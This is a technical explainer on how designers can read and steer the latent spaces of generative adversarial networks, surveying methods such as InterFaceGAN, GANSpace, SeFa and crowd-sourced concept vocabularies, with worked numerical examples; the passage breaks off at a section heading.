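# Interpreting the latent space of generative adversarial networks for designers

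## How a GAN makes a design, and what a designer needs to know about it

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of dresses, and produces new examples of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image or a shape. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training collection rather than the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the system and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with progress on either side forcing the other to improve.

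Researchers call the generator's list of numbers a latent code, and the set of all possible codes the model's latent space. Changing the code changes the output, so designers could in principle use it to control the design of a dress, a chair or a wing section. In practice, nobody can tell what any of the numbers does by looking at them, because of how the generator uses the code.

### Training and sampling

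Write $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $x$ for an image and $z$ for a latent code. Training adjusts the weights of $D$ to raise the quantity $V$ below and the weights of $G$ to lower it, in alternating steps:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1 of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from a signal, passed back through the discriminator, about which way to shift its weights.

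Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks could represent any function, the game would have exactly one solution. The generator would reproduce the distribution of the training data perfectly, and the discriminator, unable to tell real images from generated ones, would output one half every time. Real networks have no such guarantee. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when both players are neural networks, the game lacks the convexity on which the usual convergence guarantees depend. Goodfellow and colleagues described one possible failure, "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different codes to the same image. A designer would then get the same dress from many different codes.

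After training, the discriminator has no further job. To make an image, the software draws a code $z$ at random from a simple distribution, usually a normal one, and passes it through the generator once:

$$x = G(z)$$

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *GAN Inversion* that codes close together produce similar images. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, describes two ways of looking at a code. It is like a catalogue number that picks out one image, and it is also a point in a continuous space, with endlessly many other images between it and any other point. Steering the model depends on this continuity.

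### StyleGAN: from z to w to style parameters

Many attempts at readable controls build on StyleGAN, a generator introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). Older generators took in $z$ only at the first layer. StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned block of numbers and feeds the code into every layer.

A small eight-layer network called the mapping network first converts $z$ (512 numbers) into an intermediate code $w$ (also 512 numbers). Then, at each layer of the generator, a learned transformation converts $w$ into style parameters, which set how strongly each of that layer's filters contributes to the picture.

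StyleGAN converts $z$ to $w$ because training distorts how images are arranged in $z$. The software must draw $z$ from a fixed distribution, and every code it draws should give a plausible image. Suppose the training photographs include long and short dresses, with and without sleeves, but no long sleeveless ones. The space of $z$ can't have a gap for the missing combination, so training has to bend the arrangement of images to leave it out, and straight lines through the space then no longer produce clean changes. Karras and colleagues made this argument with long-haired men as the missing combination. Because $w$ doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can undo much of the bending. The researchers tested this by measuring how abruptly faces change along a path between two codes. The average was 412 in the $z$ of a traditional generator and 234 in the $w$ of the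 finished StyleGAN, where lower means smoother.

Early layers set the overall form because they work at low resolution. A StyleGAN that makes images 1,024 pixels wide has 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. Each cell of the 4×4 grid corresponds to a block of 256×256 pixels in the finished picture, so the first layers can control only large features such as outline and pose. The last layers add surface detail to an outline that is already in place. StyleGAN also rescales the signal at every layer before it applies the new style parameters, so each set of parameters controls only one layer before the next set replaces it.

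Karras and colleagues showed what the different layers control by mixing two faces. When they took the early-layer styles from face B and the rest from face A, the result had B's pose, face shape and glasses with A's colouring. When they took only the late-layer styles from B, the result had A's features with B's colour scheme and fine texture. In a model of bedrooms, the early layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the late layers the colours and materials. The layers work in much the same way for clothes. In *Neural Design Space Exploration*, Jiang, Davis and colleagues trained a later version of StyleGAN on fashion images and built a mixing panel with two sliders, a coarse one for a dress's shape and a fine one for its pattern and colour.

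The style parameters are a kind of latent space, often called StyleSpace, and they come closer than $z$ or $w$ to having one number for each attribute. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) sampled 500,000 codes from a face model, ran 40 classifiers on the resulting faces to label traits such as grey hair or lipstick, and scored how close each dimension of a space comes to capturing a single trait. Out of a maximum of 1, $z$ scored 0.31, $w$ scored 0.54 and the style parameters scored 0.75. There is no reason to expect the same figures for garments, since these scores are for faces, where ready-made classifiers exist. The drawback of the style parameters is their number, which is 9,088 in a full-size model, compared with 512 dimensions in $w$.

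### Moving one dress along a direction

To edit an image, a user adds a vector $d$ to its code. If the result changes in some recognisable way, $d$ is a useful direction, and a number $\alpha$ sets how far to go along it:

$$x^* = G(z + \alpha d)$$

In StyleGAN the same formula works with $w$ in place of $z$, and the user can add $\alpha d$ at some layers and leave the others alone.

Suppose a designer starts with a plain blue dress with short sleeves and a direction that affects sleeves. With illustrative numbers, the dress is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$, its sleeves reach the elbow at $\alpha = 1$ and the wrist at $\alpha = 2$, and it has no sleeves at $\alpha = -1$. The dress changes smoothly between these values, and the designer can keep any version. Jiang and colleagues found a direction for sleeves in their model, along with others for pattern, colour and hemline.

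The series eventually breaks down. In experiments on generated digits, *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) reports that images become patchy and unrealistic as $\alpha$ grows, and traces the limit to the range of the training data. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) concludes that a path through latent space should therefore have an end-point. The same thing can happen with dresses. *Fashioning Creative Expertise with Generative AI* describes two fashion apprentices using generative.fashion, a dress-design tool by Davis, Kim and colleagues (2024). When they dragged their designs a long way across the tool's canvas, they got strange forms and vivid colours that had little in common with the original dresses. Whether that is a failure depends on what the apprentice wanted.

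Now suppose that at $\alpha = 2$ the blue dress has long sleeves and also a floral print. This is called entanglement, which means that one direction changes several attributes at once. Using this direction, the designer cannot lengthen the sleeves without also adding the print.

Sometimes an edit changes two things at once because the direction was poorly chosen, and a better choice fixes this. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann et al., 2020) searched for directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. One of the strongest directions in its face model turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying that direction to only the first three layers gave a fairly pure turn of the head. The same method might well let a designer change the blue dress's sleeve length without changing its print, since sleeve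 length is part of the dress's form and the later layers handle surface features such as print.

Other entanglement comes from the training data, and restricting the layers does not remove it. Härkönen and colleagues found that a direction that made a car sportier also tended to move it onto an open road, while a more family-like car appeared in woods or city streets. They suspected that this came from the conventions of car advertising. Similarly, if most long-sleeved dresses in the training photographs had prints, the generator had few examples from which to learn plain ones. In the extreme case, the model does not produce the combination at all. Härkönen and colleagues' wrinkle direction aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's.

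So far the dress has been one that the model made itself. To edit an existing design, the designer first needs a code for it, and finding one is called GAN inversion. Xia and colleagues define it as a search for the code whose output comes closest to the given image $x$, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \ell(G(z), x)$$

Software can run this search for each image, which is slow and fairly accurate, or train a second network to estimate the code in one pass, which is fast but loses detail. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes hybrids that refine a quick estimate. The size of the space matters more to a designer. *The Devil is in the Details* (2024) explains that a small space, such as that of $w$, reproduces the image less exactly but keeps the code in a region where edits work well, while a larger space reproduces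 the image more exactly but lets the code fall where edits work less well. The designer may have to choose between a faithful copy that responds badly to the sleeve direction and an approximate one that responds well.

### The latent space as a map of the design space

The design space of a domain is the range of possible designs in it, such as all dresses or all airfoils. Jiang and colleagues built their tool on the hypothesis that a GAN with enough capacity and enough training data from a domain has a latent space that captures much of the content and structure of that domain's design space. If this is right, a GAN would cover more of the design space than older software does. Davis and colleagues observe that parametric tools reach new designs only by step-by-step changes to an existing one, that history-based tools return only to what the designer has already made, and that genetic tools,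 which breed designs from parents, cover only the range between the parents.

The mathematics partly supports the hypothesis, since in the ideal game the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly. But the hypothesis also needs the training set to represent the domain, and that set is a sample of what people have already made and photographed. Grabe and Zhu (2022), in *Towards Co-Creative Generative Adversarial Networks for Fashion Designers*, note that many fashion datasets consist of catalogue and social media images, heavily biased towards the people who appear in them. They also describe how the label Acne Studios chose textures from a GAN's output for its autumn 2020 menswear, which was criticised as a "math-crunched amalgam" of its earlier collections. Grabe and Zhu think it too hasty to conclude that GANs add nothing new, because the space between known garments may itself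 be worth exploring. That seems a fair reading, and it makes the hypothesis more modest. The latent space maps the training examples and what lies between them, and the map is least reliable at the edges.

The 512 numbers in $z$ have no labels, and labelling them would not help. The distribution of $z$ is the same in every direction, so its axes are no more meaningful than directions picked at random. Härkönen and colleagues illustrated the point for $w$ with a model of cats. When they held eight random directions fixed and varied all the others, almost everything about the cat changed, and when they varied only those eight, almost nothing did. The eight strongest PCA directions, by contrast, controlled pose and camera angle, while the rest controlled appearance. Trial and error with the raw numbers is impractical, because 512 sliders with just two settings each allow about $10^{154}$ combinations.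 PCA gives a much shorter list of directions, but they have no names, and according to *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), such directions are sometimes recognisable while many remain entangled.

### Four tests of a legible model

A model is legible when a designer can name its controls, predict their effects, use them on purpose, and tell what the model cannot make. A model can meet some of these conditions but not others.

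A control has a name if a term such as "sleeve length" describes the change it makes. It is predictable if the designer knows before moving the slider what will happen to a particular dress, including any side effects. A control can have a name without being predictable. The wrinkle direction, for example, has a clear name but fails on a child's face. Using a control on purpose means starting with an intention, such as lowering the hem and changing nothing else, and achieving it. Predictable controls may not be enough for this, because none of them may move the hem, or inversion may already have lost the detail that made the dress worth altering.

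The test of limits is the hardest to carry out by eye. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compares 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones, using a network that labels every pixel of an image with one of 336 kinds of object. A model of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. In its closest matches to particular photographs, the model left the missing objects out rather than drawing them badly, and the scenes looked complete without them. StyleGAN matched the real statistics for bedrooms much more closely than two older GANs, but it also made too few doors, wardrobes and people. A dress model with a similar gap, perhaps for asymmetric hems, would keep producing convincing dresses with straight hems, and nothing in the images would alert the designer.

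Researchers and toolmakers have taken five views of how to meet these tests: that a trained model already contains meaningful directions that only need to be found, that people should name the directions, that language models can supply the names, that readable parameters should be built into the model from the start, and that designers should find their own directions by looking. They disagree on whether a named direction means the same thing for every design, whether it can convey connotation and feeling, and whether readable controls help designers at all. They also disagree on how much of this applies to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step.

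## The view that meaningful directions are already there to be found

An ordinary GAN learns from images without labels for sleeves, smiles or camera angles. Even so, researchers have found straight directions in the latent space of trained models that match attributes people already have words for. On this view, a trained model already contains a direction for sleeve length, so a designer who wants a slider for it can extract that direction instead of training a new model.

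The best argument for this view is that very different methods repeatedly find the same directions. In face models, one method fits a boundary between labelled groups of codes, another looks for the directions along which codes vary most, and a third analyses the generator's weights without generating any images. All three produce controls for head rotation and gender. This agreement would be hard to explain if each method were imposing its own pattern on a space with no structure. Most of the evidence comes from faces, where the photographs are neatly aligned and ready-made classifiers can check the result, so agreement is likely to be looser for garments or chairs.

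Extracting directions from a trained model also has practical advantages. Härkönen and colleagues point out that almost no researcher or user has the computing power to train a general model such as BigGAN, which makes images in 1,000 categories. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, add that GANs designed to keep attributes separate often make worse and less varied images. Extracting directions from a trained model does not change its image quality.

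### InterFaceGAN: from labels to a direction

Shen, Gu and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, showed how to get a direction for an attribute chosen in advance. Their method, InterFaceGAN, has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of random codes and generate an image from each. Shen and colleagues made about 500,000 faces.
2. Score every image with a classifier, a network that has learned an attribute from labelled photographs. Each code now has a score for, say, smiling.
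3. Fit a flat boundary between the codes of smiling faces and the codes of unsmiling ones, using a linear support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups. In a latent space with two dimensions the boundary would be a line. With 512 dimensions it is a hyperplane.
4. Take the vector $n$, of length 1, that is perpendicular to the boundary. This is the direction.

The quantity $n \cdot z$ gives a code's distance from the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. The method assumes that the attribute's score grows in proportion to that distance:

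$$\text{score}(z) = \lambda \, (n \cdot z)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how fast the score changes. Since $n \cdot n = 1$, adding $\alpha n$ to a code raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$, whatever face the designer starts from.

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on a Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, trained on celebrity portraits. They fitted boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. On about 6,000 faces with clear-cut scores, every boundary put more than 95% of the codes on the correct side. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. This drop is probably expected, since many random faces are neither clearly old nor clearly young.

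Although the labels were yes-or-no, the resulting controls are gradual. Moving along the pose direction turned a head smoothly, all the way to profile views that are rare in the training photographs. But when Shen and colleagues moved codes more than 5 units from a boundary, the result stopped looking like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from a given boundary.

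Almost any distinction a person can use to sort images into two groups can serve as the label. Shen and colleagues picked out 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary as before, and got a direction that repaired the flaws. A fashion house could in principle do the same with its own categories, but sorting enough images is difficult. Wu and colleagues estimate that each direction needs around 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples, which is realistic only if a classifier for the attribute already exists.

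### Taking one attribute out of another's direction

A boundary fitted to sleeve length will also pick up anything correlated with sleeve length in the model's output. For two directions of length 1, the dot product $n_1 \cdot n_2$ measures how much they overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the Progressive GAN, Shen and colleagues measured 0.49 between age and gender and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses, while pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to the other attributes. They traced the overlap to the training photographs, in which old men wear glasses more often than other people.

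The correction is to subtract from the first direction the part that lies along the second:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a dress model has only two latent dimensions. The direction for sleeve length is $n_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the direction for hemline is $n_2 = (1, 0)$. One unit along $n_1$ moves the code 0.8 units along the hemline direction too, so longer sleeves bring a longer skirt. The correction gives

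$$n_1 \cdot n_2 = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8$$

$$n_1' = (0.8, 0.6) - 0.8 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)$$

The new direction has no hemline component, so the designer can lengthen the sleeves without changing the skirt. But one step along $(0, 0.6)$ raises the sleeve score by only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ times as much as a step along $n_1$. To get the same sleeves, the designer has to set $\alpha$ to about 2.8, which moves the code 1.67 units instead of 1. The more two directions overlap, the further the code must move to make the same change, and the sooner it reaches the region where images break down.

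Moving faces along the raw age direction tended to turn women into men. After Shen and colleagues subtracted the gender component from that direction, faces aged without changing gender. To add glasses while keeping age and gender fixed, they subtracted from the glasses direction its projection onto the plane containing the age and gender directions.

The correction protects only attributes that already have a direction, so if nobody has fitted one for floral prints, a print can still appear when the sleeves change. It also failed in the $w$ space of StyleGAN, where the model had learned an age direction that included glasses but was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Because the product $n_1 \cdot n_2$ was nearly zero, the subtraction removed almost nothing, and older faces still came with glasses. A product near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a control changes only one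 attribute, and a designer still has to look at the images.

### Looking for the largest changes

InterFaceGAN can only produce directions for attributes that someone has labeled. Several groups have tried to do without labels, and each needed another way to tell whether a direction is useful, the simplest being size.

GANSpace, the method of Härkönen and colleagues, draws a million random codes, converts each to $w$, and applies PCA to the results. On a StyleGAN this takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. The output is a table $V$ of directions in order of how much the codes vary along them, and the user edits an image by changing the entries of a list $x$, each of which works as a slider:

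$$w' = w + Vx$$

Härkönen and colleagues tried this on models of faces, cars, cats, churches, horses, bedrooms, landscapes and paintings. In all of them, only the first 20 or so directions made large changes to shape and viewpoint, and the later ones altered appearance and detail. In the face model, the first 100 directions accounted for 85% of the variation in $w$. Some later directions had quite specific effects when applied to only a few layers. One changed hair colour, and another changed the height of the hair above the forehead.

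The user has to find these by hand. In GANSpace's interface, the user picks a direction, sets the first and last layers it should affect, moves a slider and types in a name. A StyleGAN with 18 layers has 171 possible layer ranges, so even the first 100 directions give 17,100 possible edits. Nobody would try them all, so which ones get names depends on how patient the user is.

Härkönen and colleagues also saw slightly more entanglement in these directions than in those from supervised methods, which rely on labels. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, judged that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got better results by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.

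Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, skipped the sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, uses the fact that the first thing a generator does with a code is to multiply it by a table of weights $A$ and add a constant $b$:

$$y = Az + b$$

Adding $\alpha n$ to the code changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, and this change is the same for every starting code. If $An$ is zero, the image doesn't change at all. So Shen and Zhou look for the directions of length 1 that $A$ stretches most:

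$$n^* = \arg\max_{n \cdot n = 1} \|An\|^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{T}A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer finds in under a second. For example, if $A$ multiplied the first coordinate by 3 and left the second unchanged, SeFa would rank the first axis above the second. In StyleGAN, $A$ is the transformation from $w$ to the style parameters, and the user can choose which layers to include. *OptGAN* (2022) explains that SeFa is roughly PCA on the model's weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to its codes.

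SeFa came close to InterFaceGAN, the supervised method, on some attributes. In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, moving along SeFa's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51, compared with 0.53 for InterFaceGAN. For gender, the increases were 0.55 and 0.59. The gap was wider for age, at 0.34 against 0.50. On StyleGAN faces, users judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59% of cases.

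But SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou explain that the method ranks directions by how much they change the picture, and glasses change only a small part of it. This limitation should concern designers more than it did the researchers, because much design work involves small parts of the picture, such as a collar, a row of buttons or the radius of a corner. The method will tend to rank those last or miss them.

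### Looking for changes that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko used a different criterion, that a direction is worth having if its effect is easy to distinguish from the effects of the others. Their method starts with a set of random candidate directions and a second network, which they call the reconstructor. At each training step the software draws a code, picks a candidate at random, and moves the code a random distance along it. The generator makes one image from the code before the move and one from the code after it. From these two images, the reconstructor predicts which direction the code moved in and how far.

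Training adjusts the reconstructor and the candidates together, while the generator stays fixed. If two candidates both lengthened sleeves and added prints, the reconstructor would mix them up, so training pushes them apart until each has its own visible effect. The reconstructor also predicts distance because, without this task, the method produced directions that turned every image into the same picture. Such directions are easy to recognise but useless for editing.

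This produced a direction in BigGAN that removes the background and leaves the object untouched, which would be useful for cutting out product photographs. No one had thought to label that change. The general results are less impressive. Eleven assessors judged whether each direction had a consistent effect and changed one thing that was easy to describe. In a model of handwritten digits, they approved 47% of the learned directions and 6% of random ones. In the Progressive GAN of faces, they approved 30% of the learned directions and 29% of random ones, so the training made almost no difference. In BigGAN, the figures were 69% and 19%, but the code's own axes already scored 66%, probably because BigGAN feeds separate parts of the code into separate layers. A change that a network recognises easily may still be one that people can't put into words. For cartoon faces, the reconstructor identified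 the right direction 99% of the time, but the assessors approved only 26% of the directions.

*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) drops the reconstructor and compares edits inside the generator. It applies each candidate edit to a batch of codes, runs the edited codes partway through the generator, and subtracts what the unedited codes produce at the same layer to get the edit's effect. It then trains the edits by contrastive learning, so that each edit has a similar effect on different images and different edits have different effects.

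Yüksel and colleagues applied their method to BigGAN and to StyleGAN2 models of faces, cars, cats, bedrooms, churches and horses. Training took 12 to 20 minutes, and the directions they found included one that changes the type of a car and one that changes the shape of a necklace. For one BigGAN category, a songbird, they asked 100 people whether each of 32 directions made a semantically meaningful change. On average the answer was "yes" for 14 directions, "maybe" for 10 and "no" for 6. They report about four-fifths as meaningful, which seems to include the "maybe" directions, since the "yes" directions make up a little under half.

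All the methods so far, apart from some variants of LatentCLR, add the same vector to every code. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022) doubted that one vector suits every region of latent space, so *WarpedGANSpace* uses curved paths instead. Each control can be pictured as a landscape of smooth hills and hollows over the latent space, built from a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps. The path from any starting code goes uphill, so its direction depends on where the code is. Training shapes the bumps with the same reconstructor method that Voynov and Babenko used. Very wide bumps give nearly straight paths, so their method is a special case of this one.

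The curved paths changed the images more over the same distance. In the Progressive GAN of faces, the control for turning the head covered a range of 44 degrees, compared with 19 for Voynov and Babenko's directions and 18 for GANSpace. Tzelepis and colleagues also named the paths without asking people to label them. They ran existing classifiers for attributes such as pose, smile and skin colour over the images along each path, and matched each attribute to the path that followed it most closely. This works well for faces, but a path can only get a name that some classifier already covers, a limit that label-free methods were meant to avoid.

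### Single channels and single units

The methods above combine hundreds of numbers into each direction. Wu and colleagues asked whether single style parameters, which they call channels, could work as controls by themselves. Since a model has thousands of channels, they developed two ways to search for the useful ones.

One method looks for channels that each control one part of a picture. For 1,000 generated images, Wu and colleagues measured which pixels respond when a channel's value changes, then compared those pixels with a segmentation map, which marks regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. A channel counted as local if it matched the same region in most of the images. In the face model, 1,871 channels passed, and the largest share, 35%, controlled clothes. Separate channels set whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. A model of cars had 913 local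 channels, mostly for windows and wheels. Of the ten most localised clothing channels, the researchers judged only six to control something meaningful.

The other search starts from examples, and it is probably the one that suits designers best. The user collects a few images that share an attribute, such as grey hair. For each image and each channel $u$, the software works out how far the channel's value lies from its average over all generated images, in standard deviations. If $\mu_u$ is the mean of these deviations over the examples and $\sigma_u$ is their spread, the channel's relevance is

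$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

A channel scores high when the examples all deviate a lot in the same direction. With 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found a single-channel control for 16 of 26 facial attributes, and the top-ranked channel was a correct one for 14 of those 16. For the three attributes they tested with fewer examples (sideburns, smile and grey hair), 20 were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels that act on the relevant part of the face. It is reasonable to ask a designer for 20 pictures of puffed sleeves, but not for 20,000 labelled dresses.

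These controls also had fewer side effects than those of GANSpace or InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick, the three attributes that Wu and colleagues compared. The ten attributes without a single-channel control included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", which are all judgements that depend on several features of the face. Many of the words designers use, such as "relaxed fit", also depend on several features, so a designer would have to combine several channels to control them.

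*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined individual filters in the generator, which it calls units. Each unit outputs a coarse grid of numbers laid out like the picture. The method enlarges this grid to the size of the image, keeps the area where the numbers are high, and compares that area with the objects that a segmentation network finds in the image. The match score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. In a Progressive GAN of dining rooms, one unit matched the tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and clutter. Units in the first layer matched almost no objects, those in the middle layers matched objects and parts of objects, and those in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

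Bau and colleagues also switched units off and on, because a match doesn't prove that the unit makes the table appear. Forcing a set of tree units to zero in a model of churches removed the trees and left the buildings standing. In a model of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 they chose, but tables and chairs only shrank. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned to make a conference room without chairs. Switching door units on at a chosen spot, never in the sky, added a door in the style of the building, but only where a door was plausible.

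This lets the designer control where a change happens, which a direction does not. It also helps with repairs. Bau and colleagues took about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching those off cut the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 43.2 to 27.1. However, the labels are limited to the segmentation network's vocabulary. One unit in a living-room model responded reliably to the blank bars above and below widescreen pictures, but it got no label because the vocabulary had no term for them. People do somewhat better, though they gave a consistent name to only 201 of the 512 units in that layer.

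### Labels first or names afterwards

Every method in this section leaves some of the work to a person, and the methods differ mainly in when that work happens. With InterFaceGAN, someone must decide beforehand that sleeve length matters, and label it. The designer then gets a named slider, but never learns about directions nobody thought of. GAN Dissection has the same limit, since its list of objects is fixed in advance. GANSpace, SeFa, LatentCLR and the method of Voynov and Babenko can find unexpected directions, such as background removal, but they produce a numbered list, and someone has to move each slider, decide what it does and name it. Wu and colleagues' search by example lies somewhere in between, because the designer needs only some pictures of an attribute, not a word for it. It still can't suggest an attribute the designer hasn't already noticed.

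The second kind of work may well be more useful to designers, because looking through a list of unexpected changes is close to what they already do when they look for ideas. But looking through the list is slow, and a list of 100 directions will include repeats and changes that nobody can describe.

Much of the newer research has moved to other models. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) cites nine papers from 2023 to 2025 on editing images with diffusion models, but it stays with GANs and tries to shorten the search for directions. Vali and Bäckström train a single bent line to run through the whole latent space, as a piece of string might fill a box, and generate an image at each corner of the line. Neighbouring corners lie close together in the space, so their images tend to be alike. The user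 looks along the row of images for two neighbours that differ in just one respect, and the straight segment between them is the direction for that difference. The user then knows roughly what a direction does before trying it, and only has to find the right layers.

In a face model, a line with four corners gave a man and a woman, each facing two ways, and its three segments controlled rotation, gender and rotation back again. These attributes also come first in PCA. Longer lines produced directions for hats and beards, and in a car model one for a classic look. Vali and Bäckström asked 20 people to rank the edits against those of GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR. Their edits ranked higher for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race, and about level with the best of the others for rotation and gender. Classifier scores also showed that GANSpace's "smile" direction correlated far more strongly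 with apparent age than with smiling.

Vali and Bäckström describe the user's effort as looking over the images once. That is fair for broad changes, since rotation appeared with four corners and age with 64. But the directions for smile, hair colour, make-up and baldness came from a line with 4,096 corners, so a designer who wants control over small details would have to look through that many images.

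## The view that people should name the directions

With GANSpace and similar methods, whoever looks through the directions names them. Another view treats naming as an experiment in which many viewers describe the changes they see in their own words, and the list of controls comes from their descriptions.

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) developed this idea most fully in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*. Their opening example is a user who wants to make a picture of an outdoor market more festive. Nobody may have labeled festivity, and a search for the largest changes may miss it. So the researchers had people describe changes in images without telling them what to look for. They then built a vocabulary of single words from the descriptions and matched each word to its own direction.

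They used a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. BigGAN takes a scene type $y$ as well as a code $z$, so $x = G(z; y)$, and the user can apply the same direction to a kitchen and then to a lake.

### Choosing changes that people can describe

A random direction tends to alter many things at once, from the layout to the colours, and few people could describe that in a sentence. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for directions that leave most of the picture alone. Their software starts with a random vector $d$ of length 1 and adjusts it until the output of one chosen layer of the generator changes as little as possible:

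$$d_\ell = \arg\min_{\|d\| = 1} \; \| G_\ell(z + d;\, y) - G_\ell(z;\, y) \|^2$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the part of the generator up to layer $\ell$. The length is fixed because otherwise the best solution would be the zero vector, which changes nothing. Schwettmann and colleagues call the result a layer-selective direction.

The software finds several such directions for the last layer, then works back through the earlier layers. Each new direction must be perpendicular to those found for later layers, so that the set covers different kinds of change, from overall layout to fine detail. It then adds a final batch perpendicular to all the rest, in case it has missed a change that people would notice.

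Schwettmann and colleagues did this for 64 random codes, with 20 directions for each, for a total of 1,280. They applied every direction, with a step of 6, to four types of scene: a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor marketplace). This produced 5,120 before-and-after pairs of images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned six cents for describing the difference between the images in a pair in a sentence or two. One worker noticed new snow on a cottage, an electric blue sky and eerie dark clouds, and wrote that the scene looked colder.

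### From sentences to one direction per word

Software then corrected the spelling, reduced words to their basic forms and dropped words like "image" that don't describe the change. It also separated what had appeared from what had disappeared, so that "less green" counted as a description of the opposite direction. The cottage description became "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". The 5,120 annotations contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 recurred. Only 122 appeared in all four scene types, and 609 of the recurring ones appeared in just one.

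At this point one direction may still have eight words attached to it. To separate the words, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction for a description is roughly the sum of the directions for its words, so the direction for "tall red building" is the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". They note that this is a simplification, since red hair and red brick are different colours.

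The assumption turns the problem into a regression. Let $W$ be a table with a row for each annotation and a column for each word, with a 1 wherever the annotation contains the word and a 0 elsewhere. Let $D$ hold the direction that each annotation describes. The unknown is $E$, which holds one direction per word. The software looks for the $E$ that makes $WE$ as close as possible to $D$, with a penalty on large entries whose strength is $\lambda$:

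$$\min_E \; \|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda \|E\|^2$$

The solution is

$$E = (W^{T}W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^{T} D$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a latent space has two dimensions and three people have written "darker", "darker, snow" and "snow" about the directions $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{T}D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

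Simply averaging the two directions that people called "darker" would give $(1, 0.5)$, so every darker picture would also get some snow. The regression does better. With $\lambda = 0$, the first row of $E$ is

$$\text{darker} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[\,2\,(2,1) - (1,2)\,] = (1, 0)$$

and the snow is gone. With $\lambda = 1$, the row becomes

$$\text{darker} = \tfrac{1}{8}\,[\,3\,(2,1) - (1,2)\,] = (0.625, 0.125)$$

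This direction is shorter, and some of the snow has come back. The penalty is still worth having because it stops a word that one person used once from taking on that person's whole direction, including its accidental features.

Schwettmann and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. In the toy case, that would give about $(0.0195, 0.0096)$, which points in almost exactly the same direction as the simple average. A user can make up for the lost length with a larger $\alpha$, but that won't remove the snow. In the real data, the most common words have far more annotations, so the penalty affects them less. But two rare words that people tend to use together will probably stay mixed.

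### Whether other people recognise the words

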